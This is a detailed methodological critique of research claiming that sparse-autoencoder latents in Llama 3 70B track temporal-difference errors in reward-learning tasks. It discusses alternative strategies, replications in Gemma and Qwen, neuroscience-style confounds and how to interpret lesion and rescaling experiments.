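The table shows that the rewards helped. Of the three controls, random rewards are the hardest to interpret, because they also add unpredictable text to the prompt that could distract the model. Removing the rewards avoids that problem, and Llama still did worse. The drop was modest. In the published plots, the true rewards never raise the average probability of the correct move by more than about 0.07 over either of the other two prompts.

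Swapping the signs of the rewards should have only a small effect in this task. The agent loses 1 point on every step except the one that reaches the goal, so the rewards mainly mark where the goal is. They still do after the swap, because the goal is still the only cell with a different reward. An agent that tried to maximise the swapped rewards would stay away from the goal, but the recorded agents still head for it. Llama could learn this from their moves, which may be why swapping the signs did less harm than removing the rewards.

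The correlations were higher than in the two-step game. In every block, the latents matched the Q-values of the agents in the record better than they matched myopic values or the Q-values of an agent trained on random rewards. The same was true of errors in most blocks. Errors from the myopic model also correlated highly with the latents, which the researchers interpret as a sign that Llama tracks immediate rewards as well. For later lesion experiments, they picked four latents from four different blocks, all from block 40 onwards, that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error.

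The TD error on the grid is averaged over the whole history, which makes it smoother than the four-transition average in the two-step game. A smooth series is often easier to match, so the higher numbers on the grid do not necessarily mean that the signal is clearer there.

### Copying the best episode

A reviewer of the paper proposed that, instead of TD learning, Llama might be using the simpler strategy of finding the episode with the most points and repeating the player's actions from it. Demircan and colleagues built a look-up model of this strategy. In each state, the model gives a score of 1 to the action taken there in the best episode so far and 0 to every other action. A softmax, with a temperature fitted to Llama's behavior, turns the scores into probabilities.

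Suppose the best episode in the two-step game went Left, apple, Right. With a temperature of 0.5, the look-up model gives Left a probability of 0.88 at the start and Right the same probability at the apple. At the orange, it has no action to copy, so it gives each action a probability of 0.5. The model computes no errors and stores no running estimates.

This is a serious alternative explanation, because one good episode is enough to solve the two-step game. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, studied a similar problem in people. They examined the claim that people who seem to use model-free learning are actually choosing whole sequences of actions, such as Left and then Right, without checking where the first action has taken them. Their simulations showed that this can look like model-free learning when the only outcomes are a reward or no reward. They then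 ran experiments with outcomes from −5 to 5, which allow the two to be told apart, and found that people use both model-free learning and action sequences.

The Q-learning model predicted Llama's choices in the two-step game better than the look-up model did. On the 5 × 5 grid, the look-up model's predictions were very similar to Llama's. Each agent always began in the same place and eventually took the same route every time, so copying an old episode worked well.

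The researchers therefore made a harder grid with 7 × 7 cells and a random starting point in each episode. Llama still learned to predict the agents' moves, while the look-up model stayed around chance. In cells that an agent had visited before, but from a different starting point, the look-up model guessed at random. Llama gave the correct moves much higher probabilities, close to those of the Q-learning agent.

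This rules out copying from the single best episode, but random starting points make that strategy especially weak. Each extra step lowers the score by a point, so the best possible episode starts next to the goal and reaches it in one move. Once the record contains such an episode, no later episode can beat it, and the look-up model can suggest a move for only one of the 48 cells outside the goal.

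Other simple rules would do much better. Llama could predict the move that the agent made the last time it was in the current cell. This would work even if the agent had reached that cell from a different starting point, because a trained agent usually makes the same move in the same cell. Llama could also predict that the agent will move towards the coordinates where the +1 appears, which would work even in new cells. Neither rule needs a TD error, and Demircan and colleagues did not test either on the larger grid.

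The latents correlated more strongly with Q-values than with the look-up model's scores on both grids, and the difference was larger on the 7 × 7 grid. Part of that difference probably comes from the look-up scores themselves. If the best episode covers only a few cells, the scores are 0 almost everywhere, and scores that vary so little are unlikely to correlate strongly with the latents.

### Replications in Gemma and Qwen

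Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses with Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. On the grid, the results closely matched those for Llama, so the signal is not unique to that model. Both models predicted moves better with the true rewards than with random ones, and their latents matched the agents' Q-values and TD errors better than the alternatives.

In the two-step game, neither model played as well as Llama, and the Q-learning model predicted their choices less accurately than Llama's. The researchers published these prediction scores, where lower is better, only as plots. The axis runs from 3,000 to 6,000 for these two models and from 2,000 to 3,000 for Llama. Random guessing would score 3,188 on 4,600 free choices, so the Q-learning model may have predicted the two models' choices little or no better than chance. Yet latents in both models correlated with TD errors about as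 strongly as Llama's did.

Models that learn less about the game do not have a weaker TD latent, though they arguably should if the latent is part of how a model learns. There is more than one possible explanation for this.

The latent might reflect the text and have little to do with learning. With α and γ fixed, the TD errors depend only on the choices and points in the record, so they can be calculated for a bad player as well as a good one. A model that keeps some summary of recent outcomes as it reads, such as whether the points have been unusually high, could have a latent that correlates with δ even if its choices ignore that summary. Such correlations also appeared in the grid task, where the models only read and did not play.

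Alternatively, Gemma and Qwen might compute something useful and then fail to act on it. Other studies have found this failure in language models. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, the model used in the replication, to work through a standard bandit algorithm in writing before each choice. The algorithm gives a bonus to options that the player has seldom tried. Gemma's written calculations identified the right option 87% of the time. In those cases, the model chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried.

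The model failed there because it explored too little. When the experimenters had it try every option at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. Too little exploration is therefore unlikely to explain poor play in the two-step game, where the random episodes had usually revealed the best path already. The lack of written reasoning may matter more, since a model in the two-step game has to choose immediately, with one word. In a ten-option bandit, Gemma 2 27B tried 65% of the options when it could reason in writing first, and only about 25% when it could not.

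A newer study, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of reasoning more directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved around a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. The researchers trained probes to read the state of the game from the model's activity, and they inferred how much the model valued each state from its actions.

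When the model had to act before reasoning, the probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They placed the model within one cell of its true position in 95.5% of cases. But the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its actions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. After reasoning, the probes were less accurate, but the values predicted 45.2% of the model's actions, so its actions had become more consistent with the information in its activity.

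Pan and colleagues found a similar mismatch using the same kind of search as Demircan and colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B had a latent that tracked how many new combinations an element would open up, but the model's choices hardly depended on this quantity. The model discovered 25 elements on average in 500 trials, compared with 42 for human players. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model settles on a choice in its early layers, before the information about new combinations appears in layer 72. The TD latent in Llama 3 70B is less likely to appear too late, because it is in block 34 and the model could use it in the 46 blocks that follow.

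These studies make it plausible that Gemma and Qwen contain a useful signal but still play badly. They also show that a strong correlation is little evidence of how a model uses the information. The replications measured behavior and correlations but did not include lesions, so they leave open whether the two models fail to use a learning signal or have a latent that was never part of learning.

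## Could a latent correlate with TD error without encoding it?

Yes, it could. The latent in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, but it could be tracking a simpler signal that rises and falls with the error, such as the points just received or the length of the prompt. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they looked for values and prediction errors in the brain, and some of their tests would also work on a language model.

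### Reward is part of the error

Suppose a game pays 0 or 1 point with equal chance, so the reward has a variance of 0.25. The player's expectation varies independently of the reward, with a variance of 0.04. The prediction error is reward minus expectation, and its variance is the sum of the two, 0.29. A latent that tracks the reward and nothing else then has a correlation with the error of

0.25 / √(0.25 × 0.29) ≈ 0.93

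This latent carries no information about what the player expected. It still correlates strongly with the TD error because most of the variation in the error comes from the reward.

Neuroscientists separate the two by fitting the activity as a weighted sum:

activity = a + b × reward + c × expectation

If a latent encodes a prediction error, its coefficient on reward (b) is positive, and its coefficient on expected value (c) is negative and equal in size. If it tracks only reward, c is zero. If it tracks only expected value, b is zero and c is positive. A latent can correlate highly with δ even when c is zero, so identifying a prediction error requires checking the sign and size of c.

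The fit works only if reward and expectation vary separately. In the stable two-step game, each path always gives the same reward, so a player who keeps taking one path learns to expect exactly that reward. Only the early episodes and those just after a rule change help separate reward from expectation. Random rewards would be better. If a choice gives 0 or 6 points with equal probability, the player learns to expect about 3, and every reward differs from that.

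Demircan and colleagues report neither this fit nor a correlation with reward alone. They mainly compared against the myopic model, whose errors also subtract an expectation. That comparison tests whether future reward matters, but not whether a latent reflects any expectation at all.

### A test that does not need a learning model

The expectation in the weighted sum comes from a fitted learning model, so the result depends on that model being roughly right. In *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) avoided this dependence by using rules that any reward prediction error must obey, which Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean had published two years earlier. As Caplin (2010) explains in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, the rules apply to measured activity, not to quantities that nobody can observe.

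The experimenter offers lotteries with known odds and records the activity for each combination of lottery and prize. The rules are:

- If one prize produces more activity than another in one lottery, it must do so in every lottery that offers both.
- If a prize produces more activity when it comes from one lottery than from another, every other prize the two lotteries share must do the same.
- If the player is certain of a prize in advance, the activity must be the same whatever the prize is.

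The table shows what three signals would look like in lotteries that pay either 6 points or nothing. The last column is the absolute value of the prediction error, a simple measure of surprise.

| Chance of 6 points | Outcome | Prediction error | Reward | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
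| 100% | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prediction error signal satisfies all three rules. A reward signal violates the third because a guaranteed 6 points and a guaranteed 0 produce different activity. A surprise signal violates the first because winning produces more activity than losing in the 25% lottery but less in the 75% lottery.

The rules use only the order of the measurements, so we don't have to assume a learning rate, or that 6 points are worth exactly twice as much as 3. If a signal breaks a rule, no prediction error model can fit it, whatever the model's settings.

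Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex of human volunteers met the criteria. Activity in the anterior insula did not, and further analysis suggested that it might track how striking an outcome is. Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, applied the same criteria to magnetic recordings from people gambling.

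Researchers could easily give Llama the same test. The prompt could state the odds, give the outcome and ask for another choice, and researchers could measure the latent's activation at the next "pick". The wording would have to stay close to the original game's, because the SAE was trained only on that game.

### Position in the episode

In the two-step game, the first "pick" of an episode comes after the last payment, and the second comes after a fruit appears. Llama almost certainly distinguishes the two, because it has to track which choice it is making. So a latent that is active at the start of each episode and inactive at the fruit would be unsurprising.

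Such a latent can look like a TD latent. In the worked example, where the player takes the same path every time and earns 6 points, its correlation with δ is 0.77 over the first ten episodes, because the errors after payments are much larger than those on arrival at the orange. Over all 30 episodes the correlation drops to 0.12, because the errors on arrival are larger from the eleventh episode onward. A latent that tracks only reward would have the same correlations in this example, since the reward is always 6 after one kind of step and 0 after the other.

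The remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for each kind of step. On arrival at a fruit, the reward is always 0, so a latent that tracks reward or position stays constant, as does the myopic error once the player expects no reward there. Any remaining correlation with δ must come from something else, such as the value of the fruit. For payments, repeats of the same amount are most useful because the error can change while the reward stays the same. In the worked example, the error after a payment of 6 points falls from 6 to 0.283.

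Demircan and colleagues do not report separate correlations for arrival steps and reward steps. However, averaging the errors over four transitions almost removes the difference between the two, so a latent that marks position would have almost no correlation with the averaged errors.

However, averaging removes much of the evidence that the separate correlations would provide, so a researcher would need the unaveraged errors to run that test properly. Averaging also smooths the series, which makes the next problem worse.

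### Signals that drift slowly

Two series that change slowly will often correlate by chance. If both happen to be higher in the second half of a recording than in the first, their correlation will be high even if they are unrelated. A standard significance test assumes that the measurements are independent, so it greatly underestimates how often this happens.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed how badly this can mislead researchers. Many earlier studies had reported that some neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, fire in proportion to the Q-value of one action. Researchers usually looked for these "action-value neurons" by fitting a Q-learning model to an animal's choices and testing each neuron's firing against the model's two Q-values.

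"Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered" simulated an animal choosing between two actions, along with neurons that had no connection to the task and whose firing rates took a small random step on every trial. The usual method still classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when about 10% would pass by chance. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did follow a Q-value, so it could not tell the two groups apart.

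Real neurons gave similar results. The authors took recordings from unrelated experiments and tested them against Q-values from their simulated animal:

| Recording | Neurons classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Motor cortex of an awake monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats learning a different task | 43% |

Earlier studies had reported 10% to 40% in the striatum. Doubling the number of trials did not reduce the share of false positives, and in theory, the share should rise with more trials for neurons whose activity drifts at random.

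They addressed this by comparing each neuron with Q-values from other sessions as well as its own. A real action-value neuron should match the Q-values from its own session better than those from other days. When they reanalysed one set of recordings from rats, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The stricter test is also less sensitive, and detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that did follow a Q-value.

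The main reply was *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021), which reanalysed recordings from 27 rats with four tests designed to allow for drift. One was the comparison with other sessions. Another compared each neuron with simulated sessions, and the other two compared the Q-values with scrambled versions of the neuron's activity that drifted as much as the original. Action-value signals still appeared in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum.

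Shin and colleagues also found that the comparison with other sessions may be too strict. Their sessions all had similar sequences of good and bad options, so the Q-values in one session often resembled those in another, and a neuron that really followed the Q-values would match both. More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reported that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. The original evidence for action-value neurons was therefore much weaker than it had seemed, but the dispute did not rule them out.

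Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein made no claim about neurons that carry prediction errors. Unaveraged prediction errors often jump from one trial to the next, so they tend to drift less than values do. In the Llama study, though, the errors are averaged, and in every run they shrink as the learner gets better.

In the worked example, the errors after payment correlate at −0.93 with the episode number, and their four-step averages at about −0.99. A latent that faded as the prompt grew longer would therefore look like an almost perfect TD latent by this measure. Llama could easily produce such a signal, since the prompt numbers every episode. Real runs are less tidy because they start with seven random episodes and the model does not always take the same path, but the errors should still decline overall.

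The grid is probably more vulnerable to this problem, because its averaged errors are even smoother. If the Q-values start at zero, the averaged error rises slowly from about −1 towards zero, so any latent that rises slowly with prompt length will correlate with it. The comparison with an agent trained on random rewards does not fully control for this, because that agent never learns to predict its rewards and its errors do not level off in the same way.

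The best evidence against drift comes from the runs where the rules change halfway. Demircan and colleagues report that the block 34 latent jumps when the TD error does, which a latent that tracked prompt length would not do. A stricter test would change the rules at a different point in each run and compare the latent with the TD errors from its own run and from other runs. If the latent matched its own run no better than the others, it would be tracking something common to all of them. As with the rats, this comparison could be too strict if the runs are very similar, so varying the rewards between runs would also help.

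### Choosing the best of many latents

The researchers searched roughly 2,400 latents for the highest correlation, and the highest of so many correlations is usually high partly by luck. The next table shows how large the best correlation would be, ignoring its sign, if none of the candidates were connected to the TD error.

| Independent measurements | Typical best correlation | Exceeded in 1 search in 20 |
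|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 6,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These figures treat the 2,400 latents as independent. Many are probably related, particularly in neighboring blocks, which would make the real figures a little lower.

The first row applies to one run of the two-step game, with its 60 choices, and the last to all 100 runs of one version together, so it matters a great deal whether the researchers calculated the correlation of 0.58 within runs or over all of them. They do not specify which they did for the two-step game. For the graph task, they found the best latent separately in each run and averaged the results, so chance raises the average somewhat. For the two-step game, they later switched off the same latent in every run, which suggests that they chose it using all the runs together. There appears to be no public code that would settle the question.

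If they did pool the runs, luck in the search cannot explain a correlation of 0.58. Even over a single run, 0.58 would be unusually high by chance alone. But this assumes that the measurements are independent, and slow drift reduces the effective number of independent measurements. If both series keep 95% of their value from one step to the next, 6,000 measurements carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, which is the middle row of the table. A trend that all the runs share is a bigger problem, because adding more runs doesn't remove it.

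Researchers can easily remove the effect of luck in the search by choosing the latent using half of the runs and calculating its correlation in the other half. Ideally, the SAE would not have been trained on the second half either. If the correlation stays near 0.58, the choice of latent did not inflate it. Splitting the runs would not remove the effect of a shared trend, because the trend would be present in both halves.

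A well-known brain imaging study from 2009 shows what can happen without such checks. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found small regions of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with BERT, an early language model. The experiment used random weights, so the model had learned nothing, and recorded its activity for 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components still had a nominally significant correlation with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for the number of tests would make these correlations non-significant. The paper focuses more on effects that are too large to be chance but no larger than those in a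 model with random weights.

The paper recommends comparing a finding with what the same method produces when there is nothing to find, and suggests creating that baseline by shuffling the labels, resetting parts of the network or rotating the activation vectors at random. Twenty random versions can be enough, because a real result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05.

Some controls would be too lenient or uninformative for TD latents. Shuffling the TD errors step by step would destroy their drift, so almost any slowly changing latent would correlate better with the real errors than with the shuffled ones. Swapping the errors between whole runs would preserve the drift. Rotating the vectors and training a new SAE would tell us little, since the SAE's loss is the same for rotated vectors and it could learn the same latents in rotated form.

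### Prediction errors that resemble one another

A latent that survived all these checks might still follow a different prediction error from the one in the Q-learning model. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, worked out how similar such errors are. They considered a learner that receives rewards drawn at random from a fixed distribution and updates its expectation with learning rate α. Over many trials, the correlation between the errors of two learners with rates α₁ and α₂ is

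(α₁ + α₂) × √((2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / (2 × (α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂))

The correlation is 0.92 for learning rates of 0.1 and 0.5. It is still 0.71 for the most extreme pair, with one rate close to 0 and the other equal to 1.

A learner with a learning rate of 0 never changes its expectation, so its error is the reward minus a constant. The formula therefore also gives the correlation between a prediction error and reward. This correlation is 0.97 for α = 0.1, the learning rate Demircan and colleagues used for both games. The same problem arose in the example with rewards of 0 and 1, and it appears whenever rewards vary at random around a fixed average and the learner adjusts slowly.

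Wilson and Niv tested how much a model's learning rate affects its fit to brain activity. They used brain scans of 16 people who were choosing between options that paid small amounts of money. For most people, the fit to activity in a reward area of the brain hardly changed across 100 learning rates between 0.01 and 1. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* (2021) replied that fitting does matter in computational psychiatry, which uses such models to study mental disorders.

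Given this result, the learning rate used in the Llama study probably had little effect on which latents were found, so a slightly wrong value would not have ruined the search. For the same reason, a high correlation is only weak evidence for the particular learning rule used. Wilson and Niv found that the models become easier to tell apart when the average reward drifts during the experiment, but the two-step game has at most one sudden change.

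Signals that are not prediction errors can cause the same difficulty. In a second set of simulations, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly, without calculating values. They still classified 38% of the neurons that followed this probability as action-value neurons. Choice probability is related to the Q-values that a model would assign, and in a noisy neuron this relation often reaches significance for only one of the two actions.

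Llama is about to choose at the word "pick", so signals related to the choice, which could include the model's uncertainty, should be strong there. Uncertainty is high in the first episodes, falls as the model learns the game, and rises again when the rules change. TD error does much the same in a stable game, so a latent that encodes only uncertainty could correlate with it. This is a realistic possibility because Pan and colleagues found a latent in Llama 3.1 70B that tracked uncertainty in another game.

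Rule changes can separate TD error from uncertainty if researchers look at the direction of the latent's change. Uncertainty should rise whenever a familiar choice suddenly gives more or less reward than before, while the TD error is positive when the reward increases and negative when it decreases. The runs with changed rewards and transitions already include both kinds of surprise, so researchers with the saved activity could check whether the block 34 latent rises after good surprises and falls after bad ones.

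## What happens when the latent is switched off or rescaled?

Llama got worse at all three tasks when Demircan and colleagues switched off its TD latents. This is stronger evidence that Llama uses these latents than a correlation would be, because removing a signal that a model doesn't use should make no difference. But switching off a latent can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to prediction errors, so the strength of the evidence depends on the details of the experiments.

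### How the intervention works

In the two-step game, Demircan and colleagues intervened before each choice. Llama processed the prompt as usual up to "pick", where they took the vector produced by block 34. They scaled this vector as in the SAE's training and passed it through the encoder to get the activity of every latent. They then changed the activity of the TD latent, ran the decoder, undid the scaling and replaced the original vector with the result. Llama's remaining 46 blocks processed this new vector as usual.

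A made-up vector with two coordinates shows what this does. Suppose the vector is (5.2, 4.1) and the SAE describes it with two active latents. One has direction (1, 0) and an activity of 2. The other is the TD latent, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activity of 5. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Leaving out the scaling, these are the vectors that Llama would continue from:

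| Intervention | Activity of the TD latent | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | (5.2, 4.1) |
| Reconstruction only | 5 | (5, 4) |
| Lesion | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Lesion, with the SAE's error added back | 0 | (2.2, 0.1) |
| Scaling by −10 | −50 | (−28, −40) |

Switching off the latent moves the reconstruction 5 units along the latent's direction, and multiplying its activation by −10 moves the reconstruction 55 units. The SAE's reconstruction also omits a small part of the original vector, (0.2, 0.1), and Llama loses that part whenever a reconstruction replaces the original.

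### The results in the three tasks

| Task | Change | Llama's performance | Later blocks | Control lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | block 34 latent set to 0 | fewer points, choices less like Q-learning | not reported | choices no less like Q-learning |
| Two-step game | block 34 latent scaled by −10 | not reported | weaker correlations with Q-values and TD errors | none reported |
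| Grid | four latents set to 0 | worse at predicting moves | weaker correlations with Q-values and TD errors | very small effect |
| Graph | block 64 latent set to 0 | accuracy down from 24.3% to 18.9% | weaker match to the successor representation | none reported |

In the two-step game, the control lesion switched off the latent in block 34 that had the lowest correlation with the TD error. The researchers checked only whether this made Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Their plot of points earned compares the TD lesion only with normal play, so it doesn't show whether the control lesion would also reduce points.

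In the grid task, four TD latents were lesioned instead of one to get a stronger effect. The control lesions removed one latent from each of the same four blocks. Rescaling the four TD latents also weakened the later correlations.

In the graph task, the next word is always one of the current word's four neighbors, each equally likely, so even perfect knowledge of the network gives an accuracy of only 25%. Dividing the two accuracies by 25% shows that Llama named a possible next word about 97% of the time before the lesion and about 76% after it.

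The graph lesion also distorted the word clusters previously visible in Llama's block 65 activity. The latents in later blocks matched the successor representation less well, but their correlations with the TD error soon recovered.

### Damage from the autoencoder itself

Some of the harm could come from the reconstruction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the parts of the vector that SAEs fail to reconstruct in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Leaving these parts out made the model worse at predicting text.

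The control lesions help to rule out reconstruction error as the cause. A control lesion inserts the same kind of reconstruction as a TD lesion but removes a different latent. On the grid, Llama predicted moves almost as well as usual with four reconstructions inserted and four control latents removed, so reconstruction error cannot explain much of the drop there. The same reasoning applies to the change in Llama's choices in the two-step game, but not to the graph task, where reconstruction error could explain part of the fall from 24.3% to 18.9%.

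A simpler solution is to change one latent and leave the rest of the vector unchanged, as in the fourth row of the first table. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) define their interventions this way in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

### Controls that remove as much

The control lesions are less useful for showing that TD latents are special. A latent that is active at only 60 of 6,000 steps will usually have a low correlation with the TD error, and removing it leaves 99% of the reconstructions unchanged. Demircan and colleagues do not report how active their control latents were, so the control lesions may have removed almost nothing.

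"Lowest correlation" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the correlation closest to zero or the most negative one. A latent with a strong negative correlation might represent the negative errors that a single latent with no baseline cannot, which would make it a poor control.

A better control would be another latent about as active as the TD latent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested latents that respond to one particular token. It compared each with five random latents of similar activity, measured at the same positions in the text. Removing the single-token latents did more damage than removing the random ones, even among the quarter with the weakest activity, so the size of their activity could not explain the result.

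Another option is to use a control that changes the vector by a similar amount. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds randomly chosen latents to the control lesion until it removes a vector about as long as the one the main lesion removes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random directions scaled to the length of the edit under test. Random directions are easier to produce but probably make a weaker control, because a random direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction the model uses.

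Correlation is also a poor guide to how much a latent affects the model's output. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and removed latents that a statistical method had linked to the answer. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the vector only a quarter as much as removing the top-ranked latent did.

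They also tried to predict whether a lesion would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the vector, were right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions based on how activity and output varied together.

For Llama, researchers could avoid having to choose a control by switching off each varying latent in block 34 in turn, since there are at most a few dozen, and comparing the damage with that from switching off the TD latent. If many of the others did as much damage, the TD lesion would provide little evidence about learning.

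### Does the lesion remove an error signal?

If lesioning the TD latent hurt performance more than lesioning any matched control, the latent would be important for the task, but so are many signals that are not prediction errors. For example, Llama has to track which fruit it has reached, and a lesion that degraded this information would also lower its score.

Llama's choices became less like Q-learning after the lesion, but this could have happened without Llama losing a learning signal, because noisier choices are harder for any model to predict. If the lesion had made Llama choose at random, a Q-learning model could have predicted its choices no better than chance, which is worse than it did for normal play.

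Refitting the Q-learning model to the choices Llama makes after the lesion would help distinguish a weaker error signal from general damage. A weaker error signal should lower the fitted learning rate, because Llama would respond less to each outcome. General damage should make the choices noisier, which would change the fitted softmax temperature instead. The two can look alike in a short, stable game, so runs with a rule change would be best for this comparison.

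It would also help to measure what the lesion leaves intact. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the damage to the target by the average damage to everything else. A ratio near 1 means the lesion damaged the target about as much as everything else. In the two-step game, the target would be the change in Llama's choices after a surprising reward. For comparison, researchers could ask Llama which fruit it has just seen or how many points it got in the last episode.

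McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, made this kind of comparison in the related model Llama 3.3 70B. They pushed the model off topic by boosting an irrelevant latent while it answered a question. In 7.4% of answers, the model stopped and started again, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right". Switching off 26 latents reduced this to 5.5%, while switching off random latents did not reduce it. Switching off the 26 latents did not make the answers worse in general, since the average score for first attempts was 26.3 out of 100 before and 27.4 after.

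Setting a latent to 0 may not remove the error signal. In the earlier example of a latent with a raised baseline, an activity of 0 corresponds to an error of −6 and an activity of 6 to no error. Setting that latent to 0 would therefore have the same effect on the vector as a large negative error at every step. To remove the signal, the researchers would have to set the activity to 6.

On the grid, the averaged TD error rises as an agent learns. If a latent's activity starts near 0 and rises with the error, setting it to 0 returns it to about its level at the start of the record, when the agent was still making many random moves. Llama might then predict moves poorly because it treats the agent as a beginner. Setting a latent that tracked only the agent's progress to 0 would have the same effect.

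### Why scaling by −10 is hard to interpret

Scaling an active latent by −10 makes its activity negative, which the ReLU prevents in normal use. It also moves the vector 11 times as far as a lesion does, and later blocks may never have received a vector like the one this produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions, even plain SAE reconstruction, produce vectors outside a model's normal range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. They call it "pernicious" if the unusual vector activates pathways that play no part in normal processing, because the model's behavior may then seem to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. The danger probably grows with the size of the change. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that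 some side effects of replacing a model's activity increase with the distance between the normal and replacement vectors.

Scaling also doesn't remove any information. Multiplying activities of 0, 5, 1 and 4 by −10 gives 0, −50, −10 and −40, which changes a correlation of 0.99 with the TD error to −0.99. If the researchers looked only for the highest positive correlation in later blocks, they could have found a drop even though those blocks received a stronger signal than before. They don't say whether they ignored the correlation's sign.

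In the two-step game, Llama's choices become part of the record it reads, so if rescaling changes how Llama plays, it also changes the record and the TD errors. The correlations before and after rescaling would then come from different games. Replaying the same record with and without rescaling would fix this. In the grid task, the agents' moves don't depend on Llama, so the record is already the same in both cases, and the weaker correlations there are better evidence.

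### How later blocks can compensate

Switching off a latent can also make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar effects for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. These effects were widespread but imperfect, and they varied a lot.

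Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons' activity in steps, from its value for a true statement to its value for a matching false one, and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict.

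Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution roughly linearly as the signal changed, and 52 of these counteracted the main neurons. When the signal weakened, this counteracting effect weakened too, and the verdict was preserved better than expected. The components were doing the same thing as before the lesion, even though the result looks like a repair.

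In the reward tasks, Llama has many opportunities to compensate for a change to the latent. The researchers trained the SAE for the two-step game only on vectors from "pick", so it is suitable for changing only those vectors. The prompt still contains the points from every episode, and later blocks can attend to them. If the latent in block 34 did carry a TD error, those later blocks could recalculate it.

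The graph task may be an example of a model repairing itself after a lesion. After the lesion in block 64, the correlations with the TD error recovered, but the match to the successor representation stayed lower. Later blocks may have recalculated the error, or other latents in block 64 may already have carried a copy of it. Either way, the recovered error signal was not enough to restore the successor representation. This counts somewhat against the idea that Llama builds the successor representation from that signal, although the signal may have recovered too late to be useful.

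### A stronger test

Researchers could set the latent's signal to a chosen TD error, instead of removing it, and check whether Llama's later choices change as Q-learning predicts. They would first fit a line that gives the latent's usual activity for each TD error. They would then set the activity to the line's value for the chosen error, staying within the normal range and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged.

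For example, suppose that Llama has just picked Left at the orange, and that both actions there have a Q-value of 3. The latent reflects the latest error at the next "pick", so this is where the researchers insert an error of their choice. With α = 0.1, an inserted error of 6 should raise the Q-value of Left by 0.6. The last column shows how often the player should pick Left on its next visit to the orange, using a softmax with a temperature of 1:

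| Inserted error | New Q-value of Left | Probability of Left at the next orange |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2.4 | 0.35 |
| −3 | 2.7 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.65 |

The inserted error should change how likely Llama is to repeat the action that came before it. If Llama had picked Right at the orange, an error of 6 should make Right more likely the next time, and the probability of Left should fall to 0.35. A latent that only pushes Llama towards Left would increase the probability of Left whichever action Llama had picked. It would also affect Llama's upcoming opening choice, which in ordinary Q-learning should not change until the player reaches the orange again.

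The prompt would still contain the real points, which would contradict the inserted error, so Llama's choices might shift less than predicted. The latent would also need to track individual errors, but the block 34 latent was the best match for errors averaged over four transitions, and such an average does not show which choice was responsible.

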